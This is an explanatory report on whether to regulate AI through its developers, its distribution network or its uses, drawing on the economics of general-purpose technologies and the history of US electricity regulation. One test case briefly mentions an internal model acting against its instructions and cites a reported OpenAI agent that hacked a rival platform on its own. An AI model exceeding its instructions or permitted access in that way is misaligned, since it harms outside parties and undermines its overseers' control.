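# Governing a general-purpose technology through its uses or through its producers

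## The levels at which a technology can be regulated

A government that wants to regulate a general-purpose technology, one that many industries use as an input, has to decide whether to regulate its makers, its users, or something in between. With electricity, it can regulate the power station, the grid, or the household heater. Governments face the same choice with artificial intelligence, and legislators, companies and scholars disagree about it, partly because so few firms make a technology that so many people use.

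Only a few developers (companies that train AI models) can produce a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* credits "a handful of companies and research labs" with the most powerful systems. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), the developers with the most computing power are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. Users are far more numerous. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17 and 20% of American businesses reported using AI in the previous two weeks, with rates ranging from about 14% in retail to nearly 40% in the information sector. The Federal Reserve (2026) lists a November 2025 survey in which 41% of the labour force used generative AI. OpenAI alone claims a million business customers in *1 million businesses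 putting ai to work*.

Rules on five or ten firms are much easier to enforce than rules on millions, but those firms mostly do not know what their customers do with the product. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) describe the resulting trade-off in *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for legislators. The ability that lets a model write a phishing email also lets it write honest marketing copy, so restricting the ability limits both. Restricting only phishing avoids this problem but requires someone to monitor what people do with the model at enormous scale. The trade-off does not arise for a few uses that are harmful in any context, such as producing child sexual abuse material, but Curl and Rozenshtein think such cases are rare.

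### The AI supply chain

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to count the organisations between the chip factory and the end user. They began with 36 model providers, searched the web month by month from November 2022, and had a language model extract business relationships from more than 13,000 documents. This produced a network of about 9,700 organisations and other actors, or 4,520 after they dropped those that appeared fewer than three times. The network leaves out private deals and is densest around the big model providers, so it surely misses most of the ordinary firms near the end user.

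Chip makers are at the start of the chain. According to Curl and Rozenshtein, Nvidia has 80 to 95% of the market for AI chip design, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines that leading factories need. A chip company knows its buyers and how fast its chips run, and it can refuse a sale, but it cannot sell a chip that works for climate research and fails for weapons design.

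The chips go into data centres, many of which belong to cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from such companies. A cloud company bills by use, so it already measures how much computing each customer consumes. It can also cut a customer off immediately, whereas export controls on chips take time to have an effect. The company cannot as easily learn what a customer uses the computing for, and closer inspection could expose the customer's trade secrets.

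The developer combines computing power with data, some of it from specialist suppliers, to train the model. It has the most influence over what the model can do and which requests it refuses. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), the developer understands the model's limitations and known ways of failing, but not how customers will use it. The developer's changes also have wide effects. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) gives the example of a flaw in a model update that spreads to countless downstream products.

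A finished model reaches users in one of two ways. The developer or a cloud company can run the model and sell access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to a model on someone else's machines. Whoever runs the API can monitor requests, change the model or close an account. Alternatively, the developer can publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and run, which makes it an open-weight model, but the developer cannot then recall the copies.

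The next level is application builders, who turn a general model into a product such as a coding assistant, a customer-service agent, or a program that sorts job applications. They add their own data, filters, and a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions the model receives before the user's request. Several firms in one chain may each add such instructions. *Position is Power (2025)* points out that each firm sees only its own, so a firm that notices bias in the output cannot tell whether the cause is its own instructions, another firm's, or the combination.

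The deployer is the organisation that puts the system to use for a particular purpose, such as a bank that uses it to assess loan applications. It understands the purpose and the people affected better than anyone earlier in the chain, and it can add human review or stop using the system. But it may not know about weaknesses that the developer found in testing. The end user, who may be the deployer's employee or a member of the public, chooses what to ask and what to do with the answer. Reed and colleagues add the recipient, who is affected by the result but had no part in producing it, such as a rejected loan applicant. Some harms also depend on an outside business, such as a marketplace that ships chemicals or a social network that spreads a fake video.

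Terms vary between texts. *Regulating AI Agents (2026)* explains that the European Union's AI Act distinguishes providers of models, providers of systems and deployers. The Act's "provider" of a model is roughly what this report calls the developer. Reed and colleagues reserve "deployer" for the intermediate firm that adapts the model.

These parties fall into three levels, where a level is a place in the chain at which a rule can attach:

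- Production covers the developer and its inputs: chips, data, and the computing power for training.
- The network covers whoever carries a finished model to others, which means cloud hosts, API services and the websites that distribute open-weight models.
- Use covers application builders, deployers and end users.

Companies do not fit neatly into these levels. A cloud company belongs to production when it rents out machines for training and to the network when it hosts the finished model for other firms. Google rents out computing power, supplies data through YouTube, trains models and sells a chatbot. The links between companies do not always follow a simple sequence either. In Cen and colleagues' data, ByteDance, itself a developer, gets OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft. For this reason, Curl and Rozenshtein advise legislators to regulate the role a company plays in bringing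 about a harm, regardless of which company plays it.

No one in the supply chain sees all of it. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a risk may stay hidden from the business that finally uses the system: an earlier firm may keep what it knows confidential, it may not realise that it has created a risk, or the risk may come from the interaction of several firms' components and appear only once the system is running. If that is right, a law that puts every duty on one party will hold it responsible for risks it could neither know about nor control.

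### Addressee, trigger and governed conduct

Arguments about "regulating models" or "regulating uses" usually conflate three decisions that a legislator can make separately. The legislator chooses the addressee (the party that bears the duty), the trigger (the fact that makes the rule apply), and the conduct the rule governs (what the addressee must do or stop doing).

The familiar labels "use-based", "model-based" and "entity-based" describe what triggers a rule, but not who must act or how. A use-based rule applies because of what someone uses an AI system for, such as deciding whom to hire. A model-based rule applies because of a property of the model, most often that its training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations, known as a compute threshold. An entity-based rule applies because of a property of the company, such as its annual spending on AI research.

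Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe a hybrid of model-level and company-level regulation. A statute could cover any developer that has trained at least one model with 10^26 operations in total, and require that developer to guard against sabotage by its own staff. The compute used to train one model would determine whether the statute applies, but the obligation would fall on the company and concern its personnel security, which might have nothing to do with that model.

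A law with a use-based trigger can likewise impose duties on others besides users. Texas's House Bill 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, would have applied to AI systems whose decisions materially affect access to jobs, loans, insurance and similar goods. It would have imposed duties, mainly writing risk-management plans and impact assessments, on developers and distributors as well as on the businesses using the systems. Someone who opposes "regulating models" because of the burden on developers therefore has to check who must comply with a bill, even if its trigger is use-based.

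### Before harm and after it

Regulation at any of these levels can apply before or after harm occurs. Rules that apply before harm include licences, technical standards, tests before release, and duties to disclose how a model was built. Liability applies afterwards, when an injured person sues or a public authority brings a case, though the prospect of paying damages also gives companies a reason to take care beforehand.

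Curl and Rozenshtein tie the choice between prevention and liability to the kind of harm. Prevention matters most where harm is irreversible or fast, as with a cyberattack on a power system, because compensation cannot undo it. But prevention requires legislators to predict what will go wrong, and with a technology that has so many applications, they may restrict far too much. Liability lets courts learn from actual cases, but people are hurt while the courts learn. Under preventive rules, companies pay first for compliance and usually pass the cost on to customers, whereas under liability the victim bears the loss and must then find a lawyer and a defendant who can be sued and has money.

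Assigning liability also requires choosing a level. A traditional principle of tort law, the body of law on compensation for wrongful injury, assigns responsibility to whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply. Curl and Rozenshtein apply this principle to a model that produces plausible but false medical advice. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the deployer could have added a warning, the platform that carried the advice could have labelled it, and the user could have checked it. Reasonable people will disagree about which of these would have been cheapest.

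*Law at the Speed of AI (2026)* notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, to manufacturers of defective components and software. Claimants may therefore be able to sue these manufacturers as well as the seller of the final product. California has barred defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that US Senate negotiators had drafted a bill combining a duty of care for AI firms with a government power to block unsafe models.

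### Four test cases and the main positions

Four cases will serve to test proposals for placing rules at one level or another.

- An employer screens job applicants with a tool that a software vendor built on another company's model, and the tool discriminates against one group. The cause could lie with any of the three firms.
- A malicious user asks a model for help with a cyberattack. Taken singly, many of the requests look like those of an engineer testing a company's defences.
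- A developer uses a new model only inside its own company, and the model acts against its instructions. There is no customer, no sale and no outside deployer. That AI agents can exceed their limits is no longer hypothetical: Reed and colleagues cite a July 2026 report in *The Times* of an OpenAI agent that hacked a rival platform by itself.
- A firm downloads a foreign open-weight model, alters it, and sells it in a product. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, observe that small states in particular struggle to enforce their rules against a developer abroad. The model need not be a weak one, either. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model trailed closed models by only six to seven months in cyber capabilities.

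The main positions differ over what should primarily trigger regulation. Supporters of use-based rules would govern AI applications sector by sector, using existing law where possible. Lorica (2026) calls this his default in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*. Supporters of model-based rules want developers to bear the burden of compliance so that everyone else can use the technology freely. The most prominent American attempt at this was California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have frontier regulation cover the large companies at the frontier, regardless of which models they are building, though they would allow some use-based and model-based rules. Others would place duties at several levels at once, as the EU's AI Act already does. Reed and colleagues favour a version in which the regulated business that uses the AI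 remains primarily responsible, while developers and intermediaries answer for the risks they helped to create.

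## What the economics of general-purpose technologies implies for regulation

In the economics of general-purpose technologies, a cost that slows the improvement of an input used by many industries also slows innovation in all of those industries. This is a reason to doubt that model-based rules can burden a few developers and leave everyone else free to use AI, as their supporters hope. But the standard theory leaves out accidents and misuse, so it helps trace who bears the cost of a rule without settling whether the rule is worthwhile.

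### What makes a technology general-purpose

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies*, define a general-purpose technology by three characteristics: pervasiveness, continuing improvement, and innovational complementarities. Semiconductors have all three. Manufacturers put the first transistors in hearing aids, then in radios, televisions and computers, and eventually in cars. The price of a kilobit of memory fell from over four dollars in the early 1970s to less than a cent two decades later. Better chips also gave other industries more reason to innovate. Banks, for instance, wrote their own software for processing transactions and changed their procedures to suit it. Innovational complementarity means that improving the technology raises the returns to research in the industries that use it, and that innovation in those industries raises the returns to research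 on the technology.

The electric motor is a clear historical example of a general-purpose technology. Around 1900, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the horsepower installed in American manufacturing, and by 1930 they supplied more than 80%. Productivity rose partly because power became cheaper and partly because owners could rearrange their factories. A steam engine drove machines through belts and shafts, so the owner had to group machines by how much power they needed and keep them near the engine. Small electric motors let the owner put each machine wherever the work required it. Factory owners spent years on this redesign, which the motor makers could not do for them, and they would have had little reason to undertake it if motors had stayed expensive and unreliable.

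### Why both sides innovate too little

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model has one producer and many application sectors, which are industries that buy the technology as an input and build on it. The producer chooses the quality of the technology, z, which for a microprocessor would include its speed and transistor count. Each application sector chooses the level of its own technology, T, such as the performance of the personal computers it builds around the chip. Raising either z or T requires more spending on research.

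A sector chooses the level of its own technology, T, to maximise π(w, z, T) − C(T), where w and z are the price and quality of the input, π is the sector's earnings before research costs, and C is its research cost. The important assumption is that ∂²π/∂z∂T is positive, so a sector gains more from improving its own technology when the input is better. The producer earns w − c on every unit it sells, where c is the cost of making one. Sectors with a higher T buy more units, so a rise in T also makes raising z more profitable for the producer. Improvement on either side therefore encourages improvement on the other, and a slowdown discourages it.

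Two externalities follow. An externality is an effect on other people that a decision-maker has no financial reason to consider. The vertical externality is between the producer and each application sector. When a factory owner redesigns the plant around electric motors, the motor maker gains extra sales, but the owner doesn't take that benefit into account. The motor maker likewise ignores the factory owner's share of the benefit when deciding how much to improve the motor. Each therefore invests less than would be best for the two together.

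The horizontal externality is between application sectors. If one sector innovates and buys more, the producer has a reason to improve the technology, and every other sector gets a better input without paying for the improvement. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg give the example of the US Defense Department, which was willing to pay for advanced components in the 1950s and 1960s and so helped build the microelectronics industry that civilian firms later used. Large private buyers such as IBM and the Bell telephone companies had a similar effect.

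No single price gives both the producer and the application sectors the right incentive to innovate. If the producer sells at the cost of production, the application sectors keep the whole gain from their own research, but the producer earns nothing to fund its research. If the producer can charge every customer exactly what the input is worth to them, it has a full incentive to innovate, but its customers have none. Any price in between gives both a partial incentive. Open-weight models that anyone may download for free are close to the first case, because application builders keep what they earn and the developer has to pay for training out of some other business.

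This is why Bresnahan and Trajtenberg expect "too little, too late" innovation under arm's-length trade, in which the parties' only dealings are buying and selling. To prove that z and every T fall short of the social optimum, they must also assume that the producer's share of the total gain does not rise with quality. They consider this plausible but accept that it could be false.

Binding contracts over future technology would help, but they are hard to enforce, and each sector would rather leave the work of making them to another. Better information also helps. Personal-computer makers could start designing around Intel's next chip before it existed because they knew roughly what it would do and when it would arrive. In the multi-period version of the model, the quality of the general-purpose technology (z) and the technology levels of the sectors that use it (T) settle higher when each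 side can better foresee what the other will do. Requiring developers to give notice of changes to their models might therefore increase innovation among their customers, even though it would burden the developers.

When Bresnahan and Trajtenberg wrote, the American chip industry and some scholars wanted stronger intellectual property, limits on foreign competition and looser antitrust rules for producers. They warned against evaluating these measures in isolation, because helping the producer also changes the returns of every firm that uses its product. The warning also applies to measures that burden the producer. *Fine-Tuning Games* (2023) examines a narrower version of the problem, the bargain between a model's maker and the firms that adapt it.

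### A worked example

A small example illustrates the mechanism. The numbers are hypothetical, and only their pattern matters.

Suppose two application sectors, A and B, each create value z(1 + T) and give the producer half of it in place of a price. Research costs each sector T² and the producer z². An extra unit of T earns a sector z/2 and costs it 2T, so the sector stops at T = z/4. The producer collects half the value from both sectors, so when they choose the same T, an extra unit of z earns the producer 1 + T and costs it 2z. The producer therefore stops at z = (1 + T)/2. Solving the two equations gives z = 0.57 and T = 0.14.

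A planner who counted the whole value would choose T = z/2 and z = 1 + T, which gives z = 2 and T = 1. Total value after research costs would be 2, compared with 0.94 in the market. Changing the split does not close the gap, because z never exceeds 1 and T never exceeds 0.14, whatever share the producer receives.

Now suppose that regulation makes research more expensive, either for the producer or for sector A.

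| Case | Producer's z | Sector A's T | Sector B's T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market without regulation | 0.571 | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| Social optimum | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Producer's research costs 25% more | 0.444 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Sector A's research costs 25% more | 0.563 | 0.113 | 0.141 |
| Sector A's research costs five times as much | 0.541 | 0.027 | 0.135 |

If the producer's costs rise by 25%, z and both sectors' T fall by 22%. If sector A's costs rise by 25%, its own T falls by 21%, but z and sector B's T fall by only 1.4%. Sector A's higher costs affect B only by slightly weakening the producer's incentive to improve the input.

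In the unregulated market, however, the producer spends 16 times as much on research as sector A does, so a 25% increase in the price of research costs it 16 times as much money. To impose the same cost on sector A at its original level of research, the government would have to make that research five times as expensive. Sector A's T would then fall by 81%, while z and sector B's T would each fall by about 5%. A burden on the producer still spreads further, but much of the contrast in the 25% comparison came from the producer's larger spending on research.

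These results also depend on the burden being a cost that grows with research. A fixed cost, such as the price of filing an annual report, would not change z or T unless it drove a firm out of the market. A use-based rule can affect every other use if it is severe enough. If the government banned the technology in sector A, the producer would lose half its market, and z and sector B's T would fall by 53%. The effect would be smaller in a real economy, which has more than two sectors.

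### Adding harm to the theory

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg treat the earnings of the application sectors as a measure of what society gains. In their model, nobody outside the chain of producers and application sectors is harmed, so more innovation is better until its cost exceeds its return. This is a reasonable simplification for a paper about growth, but it leaves out harm to outsiders, which is most of what AI regulation is meant to prevent.

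Harm to bystanders can reverse the conclusion. Suppose, in the worked example, that each unit of z also does harm of h to bystanders, and neither the producer nor the sectors pay for it. The market still settles at z = 0.57, but the best level is now 2 − h, so the market produces too much quality if h is above 1.43. A rule that slowed the producer could then be an improvement even though it slowed every application sector too. The spread of an upstream burden to every sector is a reason to count its cost carefully, but whether the burden is justified depends on how much harm it prevents, which the innovation model does not include.

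A developer's safety improvements also spread to everyone who builds on its model. If the developer makes the model less likely to invent facts or leak personal data, the bank, the hospital and the recruitment firm that use it all benefit, and none of them has to solve the problem separately. The developer collects only part of that benefit, so it will tend to invest too little in safety for the same reason it invests too little in quality. The theory can therefore be used to argue for rules on developers as well as against them. The argument for rules is weaker for abilities that have both honest and harmful uses, such as finding software vulnerabilities.

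*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) builds harm into a model with many sectors. Each sector can stay with an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be dangerous, and society becomes more optimistic as time passes without a disaster. If a disaster comes, some sectors will be unable to switch back, and the damage will be proportional to how capable the technology has become.

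Gradual adoption is best in this setting, starting with the sectors where the potential damage is smallest. If the damage would exceed the technology's benefits, faster improvement can justify slower adoption, because the damage grows with the technology's capability. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with an example in which there is a 20% chance that a disaster is possible and, if it is, it is expected in 20 years. The example also assumes that half the sectors cannot switch back and that the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. The inputs are largely guesses, so the direction of the result deserves more weight than the number of years.

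Private firms adopt too quickly in this model because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on each sector, equal to the expected damage that its firms ignore, would correct this. A uniform tax generally would not, because although it delays adoption in every sector, the firms that expect to bear the least damage themselves still adopt first, and their use may be the most dangerous to others. Acemoglu and Lensman mention disinformation, which may be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. A uniform tax can restore the optimum only if the sectors that do more damage to society also suffer more of it themselves.

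Sector-specific taxes require the government to know a great deal about each sector. Acemoglu and Lensman consider an alternative that lets low-damage sectors use the technology freely but makes the most dangerous ones wait until a set date. Combining this restriction with a uniform tax generally works better than either measure alone. If developers pass on the costs imposed on them through their prices, those costs resemble the uniform tax, so the result gives some support to pairing modest upstream rules with restrictions on the most harmful uses.

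Acemoglu and Lensman's model offers only some support, though, because it takes the technology's rate of improvement as given and has no producer for a tax to discourage. It therefore omits the feedback between producer and users, which Bresnahan and Trajtenberg model without including harm. Harm in Acemoglu and Lensman's model also arises only in sectors that have adopted the technology, so their analysis has little bearing on a developer whose unreleased model causes damage from inside the company.

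### Whether AI fits the concept

Some economists doubt that general-purpose technologies are a real class. The economic historian Alexander Field objected that the cotton gin had large effects despite having a single purpose, and that the felt-tip pen has hardly any effect despite its many purposes. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, reply that the pen fails their definition because it has close substitutes. Their definition has six characteristics. A general-purpose technology has no close substitutes, has many applications, and starts out crude before growing more complex. It also complements the technologies that support it, those it makes possible, and some that transform society or politics.

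Bekar and colleagues admit that the boundary is blurred. The electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, but people can argue about when that changed. Economists accept similar vagueness when they speak of oligopoly without fixing a number of firms. Bekar and colleagues also define these technologies by their characteristics, not by their effect on national productivity, so the lack of a productivity boom would not disqualify AI. That lack would not be surprising at this stage, since Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, finds that steam and electricity had large effects on productivity only after a substantial lag.

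Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, accept the concept of a general-purpose technology but argue that it doesn't fit AI. They describe AI as a large technical system in the making, closer to an infrastructure such as the internet than to a single invention such as the electric motor. Part of their case was that an algorithm that recognised images could, at the time, seldom do anything else. Developers now sell one model for writing, programming and customer service, so that part of the case is much weaker.

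The rest of Vannuccini and Prytkova's argument has held up well. They point out that AI combines algorithms, computing power and data, each with its own market, regulations and pace of development, and they expected concentrated market power and high set-up costs. AI can be a system of this kind and also a general-purpose technology, just as electricity is a general-purpose technology that depends on a grid. But if they are right about the system, the single producer in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model represents several industries, and a shortage of chips or a rule on cloud companies could hold back application sectors as much as a rule on developers.

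*The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) tests generative AI, which produces text, images and code, against the three marks of a general-purpose technology. Continuing improvement is the easiest to establish. The cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024, and the price of computing power on graphics chips fell by an average of 24% a year between 2007 and 2024.

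How pervasive AI appears depends on what one counts. The consulting firm McKinsey reported in November 2025 that 88% of firms used AI, about five times the Census Bureau's figure. Baily and colleagues attribute much of the gap to McKinsey's reliance on large corporations, while the Census sample represents firms of all sizes. Surveys of workers show widespread but fairly light use. Gallup found that half of American workers had used AI at work by the last quarter of 2025, but only 13% used it daily. In May 2026, 31% of job advertisements in the information sector mentioned AI skills, compared with 7% across all sectors.

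The evidence for innovational complementarities is thinner. Firms have built coding tools, robotics software and agents that handle medical paperwork on top of general models, as the theory would predict. But Baily and colleagues consider it an open question whether ordinary companies will reorganise themselves as factories did around the electric motor. They cite Bresnahan's more recent observation that AI adoption had concentrated in firms that needed little complementary innovation, such as those that were digital from the start. In *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb assume that AI is a general-purpose technology but also call that question open.

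AI is already so widely used that a rule on developers would affect many industries. How much the rule would reduce innovation in those industries depends on how strongly their own research responds to better models, which nobody has measured well. The vertical externality may also be weaker than in the original model, because developers do not deal with their customers only at arm's length. Anthropic, for example, sells its own programming tool, Claude Code, and so keeps more of the gain from improvements that help programmers.

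### Diffusion and national gains

A firm gains little from a better AI model if it cannot change how it works. Economists call these changes co-invention, and Agrawal and colleagues review evidence that the cost of co-invention explains much of the delay between adopting a technology and profiting from it. Large firms and firms in large cities adopted advanced internet software sooner, apparently because they had the staff and expertise to adapt to it. American hospitals that installed electronic medical records without enough health-technology workers nearby had substantially higher costs and little benefit even six years later. A compliance duty on businesses that use AI adds to these costs and is likely to burden small firms most, for which adaptation is already hardest.

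The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a country makes larger and more lasting gains in national power by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy than by dominating innovation in a few new industries. The usual account attributes a country's rise to that dominance and the profits it brings while the lead lasts. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in important parts of the chemical industry, but the United States was better at spreading machine-based manufacturing across many trades, and it became the leading economic power. Japan later took the lead in consumer electronics and some kinds of semiconductors without overtaking the United States, where computers spread more widely. Ding attributes such differences largely to institutions that train many ordinary engineers rather than a small scientific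 elite.

A few historical cases cannot prove that AI will follow the same pattern. Being first could matter more if the leading developer's models speed up its own research and the lead keeps growing. The economist Jason Furman takes an intermediate view in an interview with the *Harvard Gazette* (Sweet 2026, *Who'll win AI race?*). He thinks being first will probably matter only in some areas, while AI systems that go rogue will be a problem for every country.

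A larger share of people use AI in the United States than in China, but China has more users. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites Microsoft estimates from November 2025 that 26.3% of working-age Americans use AI, compared with 15.4% in China. CSIS calculates that this is about 58 million Americans and 150 million Chinese. Microsoft, which sells AI, also claims that no general-purpose technology has ever spread faster. User counts provide little information about co-invention, the part of diffusion that took longest with electricity.

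If Ding is right, a government that wants economic growth should worry at least as much about rules that slow adoption in ordinary firms as about rules that slow its leading developers. In the worked example, by contrast, the producer's burden did the wider damage. The two conclusions are consistent when countries are considered separately. A country that imports its models has little influence over z, which depends mainly on developers and governments elsewhere, but its own rules on employers, banks and hospitals directly affect T. For such a country, heavy duties on every business that adopts AI could reduce growth more than duties on the foreign developer would, provided the developer continues to sell there.

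## How electricity was regulated: power stations, grids, wiring and appliances

American governments regulated each part of the electricity system, mostly for different reasons. State commissions controlled power companies' prices because the companies had local monopolies. Cities, and much later the federal government, made rules for the wires because bad wires killed people and badly run ones caused blackouts. Fire insurers wrote the first rules for electricity inside buildings, and cities later turned them into law. There is good evidence that some appliance rules worked. The evidence on price regulation is weaker, and economists have argued over the subject for decades.

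### Local monopolies and their prices

In the 1880s an American electric company needed a franchise, which was a city's permission to run wires along its streets. Franchises usually lasted for a fixed period, and cities often gave them to several companies for the same area. In 1907 about 45 firms had the legal right to supply Chicago. Franchises also invited corruption. *Capture or contract?* (Lyon and Wilson, 2012) mentions many stories of city governments that threatened to let in a competitor unless the existing company paid a bribe.

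In June 1898, Samuel Insull, the head of the Chicago Edison Company, proposed to the electric industry's trade association that each company have a territory to itself and, in return, let a public body set its prices at cost plus a reasonable profit. Insull argued that competition frightened investors, who then charged electric companies high interest. Rival companies usually merged, he said, which left the merged company with duplicate equipment and expensive debt. He argued that a protected company could borrow at lower rates and charge its customers less.

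Most of Insull's colleagues found this too radical, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Our Industry's Declaration of Independence*. They had changed their minds by 1907, largely because they feared cities would take over their companies. Bradley's *The Origins of Political Electricity* (1996) describes how Insull used that fear to win support for state regulation.

Massachusetts had regulated electricity since 1887 and New York since 1905, but state regulation began to spread quickly in 1907, when New York strengthened its commission and Wisconsin created one that other states copied. According to the Cato Institute, the Wisconsin commission's main powers were to set prices, decide whether new companies could enter the market, and control companies' new capacity and their sales of shares and bonds. By 1915 there were 33 such commissions.

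These powers had a legal basis in *Munn v. Illinois*, a case from the 1870s in which the US Supreme Court upheld price limits for Chicago grain elevators. The Court reasoned that some private businesses were "affected with the public interest". *The Public Law of Public Utilities* (Macey and Richardson, 2025) recounts how judges argued for about sixty years over which businesses qualified. In the 1930s the courts accepted that legislatures could decide.

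A commission sets prices by first working out how much revenue the company may collect:

R = O + rB

Here R is the permitted revenue, O is the company's operating costs (including depreciation and taxes), B is its rate base, and r is the rate of return the commission allows. The rate base is the value of the plant, wires and other assets the company uses to serve the public. A company with a rate base of $100 million, an allowed return of 8% and operating costs of $30 million may collect $38 million. If it expects to sell 400 million kilowatt-hours, its average price will be 9.5 cents per kilowatt-hour.

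The formula gives the company a reason to build. Adding a $10 million substation raises its permitted profit by $800,000 a year, while finding a cheap way to avoid needing the substation leaves that profit unchanged. *Is Our 20th-Century Grid Up to the Current Task?* (2026) describes this bias towards capital spending as tolerable while the aim was to build a standard network at scale, but more costly now that software and flexible demand can replace some equipment. The bias is strongest when the allowed return is higher than investors would have demanded.

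Bradley, a critic of regulation, doubts that commissions had a problem to solve. The average price of a kilowatt-hour fell from 3.36 cents in 1902 to 2.48 cents in 1912, and output almost quadrupled between the turn of the century and 1910. A monopolist would normally restrict output to keep prices high. But steam turbines and alternating current were also making electricity much cheaper to produce and transmit in those years, so prices could have fallen quickly even if companies were keeping much of the savings.

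### Whether the commissions lowered prices

Until the 1960s most economists assumed that commissions kept electricity prices down, but nobody had tested this. In 1962 Stigler and Friedland's *What Can Regulators Regulate?* compared American states in the early 1920s, about a third of which had no state regulation before 1920. After adjusting for income, urbanisation, fuel prices and the share of cheap hydroelectric power, they found that prices were less than 5% lower in the regulated states, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The result persuaded many economists to test the effects of regulation rather than assume them.

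However, the figure was wrong. The economist Sam Peltzman explained in the Chicago Booth Review (1993) that Stigler and Friedland had miscoded the variable for regulation and used the wrong kind of logarithm. With these errors corrected, the same data imply that regulation lowered prices by about a quarter and raised output by more than half, though the estimate is still statistically weak.

It may also reflect which states chose to regulate. In *Demand for state regulation of the electric utility industry* (1978), the economist Gregg Jarrell found that states with competitive electricity markets were the first to adopt commissions. Lyon and Wilson report that these states already had lower prices, and that their prices then fell more slowly than elsewhere. Anyone comparing states in the early 1920s could therefore have credited the commissions with low prices that existed before them. Jarrell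 concluded that the utilities had captured their regulators, meaning the commissions served the companies they were supposed to control.

Slower price cuts could also have a more innocent explanation. Companies may have held back from building power stations because they distrusted city governments, and a fair state commission may then have allowed higher prices to pay for new ones. If so, investment should have risen once state regulation took effect. Lyon and Wilson tested this with census data collected every five years from 1902 to 1937, comparing investment before and after the change and adjusting for urban growth, manufacturing and existing capacity.

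They found that regulation reduced investment. They estimate that in a state with average urban growth, it cut the five-year growth of private generating capacity by 51 percentage points, from a typical rate of 117%. They calculate that without state regulation, the average regulated state would have had 75% more capacity in 1937. Fast-growing California would have had 195% more, and New Hampshire 2% more.

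These results favour Jarrell's account, but the exact numbers are uncertain. The data set has only 293 observations, and the projections for 1937 compound an uncertain effect over several periods. In Lyon and Wilson's simplest comparison, the estimated effect of regulation was close to zero. It became large only when they allowed for lasting differences between states, which they had good reason to do.

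All three studies compare state commissions with city franchises, and cities often controlled prices too, so the studies don't show what an unregulated monopoly would have charged. In the 1980s, the economists Greene and Smiley simulated this for a later period and estimated that an unrestrained monopoly would have charged 20 to 50% more than regulated utilities did. Factories in the 1920s could still generate their own power, which limited what a utility could charge them, and households used little electricity except for lighting. So commissions may have improved little on city regulation at first but restrained prices later, once customers had no practical alternative.

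### Owners beyond a state's reach

A state commission could inspect a local utility but had little power over an owner in another state. In the 1920s financiers bought up utilities through holding companies, which exist to own shares in other companies. Some holding companies had as many as ten layers of other companies between them and the utility that sold the power. By 1932 three holding-company groups controlled 45% of American electricity generation.

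GAO's *Electricity Supply* (1991), testimony from the auditing agency of Congress, summarises the holding companies' abuses. They overcharged their own utilities for services, construction and materials, and loaded them with debt to prevent rate reductions. Because commissions based prices on costs, customers could end up paying the inflated charges. The commissions often could not examine the holding companies' books.

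The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 required parent companies of utilities to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which could break up groups whose utilities did not form a connected system. The act was entity-based, in that it applied to companies because of what they owned. The number of registered holding companies fell from 216 in 1938 to 18 in 1958.

The other law, the Federal Power Act, dealt with sales across state lines. In 1927 the Supreme Court had ruled that Rhode Island could not set the price of power that one of its utilities sold to a company in Massachusetts, and no federal regulator existed to do it instead. The 1935 law gave a federal commission authority over interstate wholesale prices. It left retail prices and most decisions about generation to the states. That division still holds (Gocke 2024, *Public Utility's Potential*).

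The holding-company law achieved its main purpose within about twenty years and then remained in force for almost fifty more. By 1995 SEC staff worried that a law written for "the problems of a different era" was preventing utilities from adapting to new competition. They proposed changes that would have cut applications under it by about 64%. Congress repealed the law in 2005.

### Radiation and smoke

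Electricity from a nuclear reactor is identical to electricity from a dam, so regulating electricity users would not make a reactor less likely to melt down. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 therefore made plant operators responsible for safety. Under the traditional procedure, a company needs a construction permit, and federal reviewers must examine the site and the design before it gets one. The company then needs a second licence to run the finished plant. Federal inspectors visit the plant throughout its life and can order it to shut down.

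States continued to regulate the same plants for other purposes. In 1983 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that blocked new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste, because it accepted that California was worried about cost. The Court treated radiation safety as a federal matter but said, in a passage Gocke quotes, that the need for new plants and their economic feasibility were "characteristically governed by the States".

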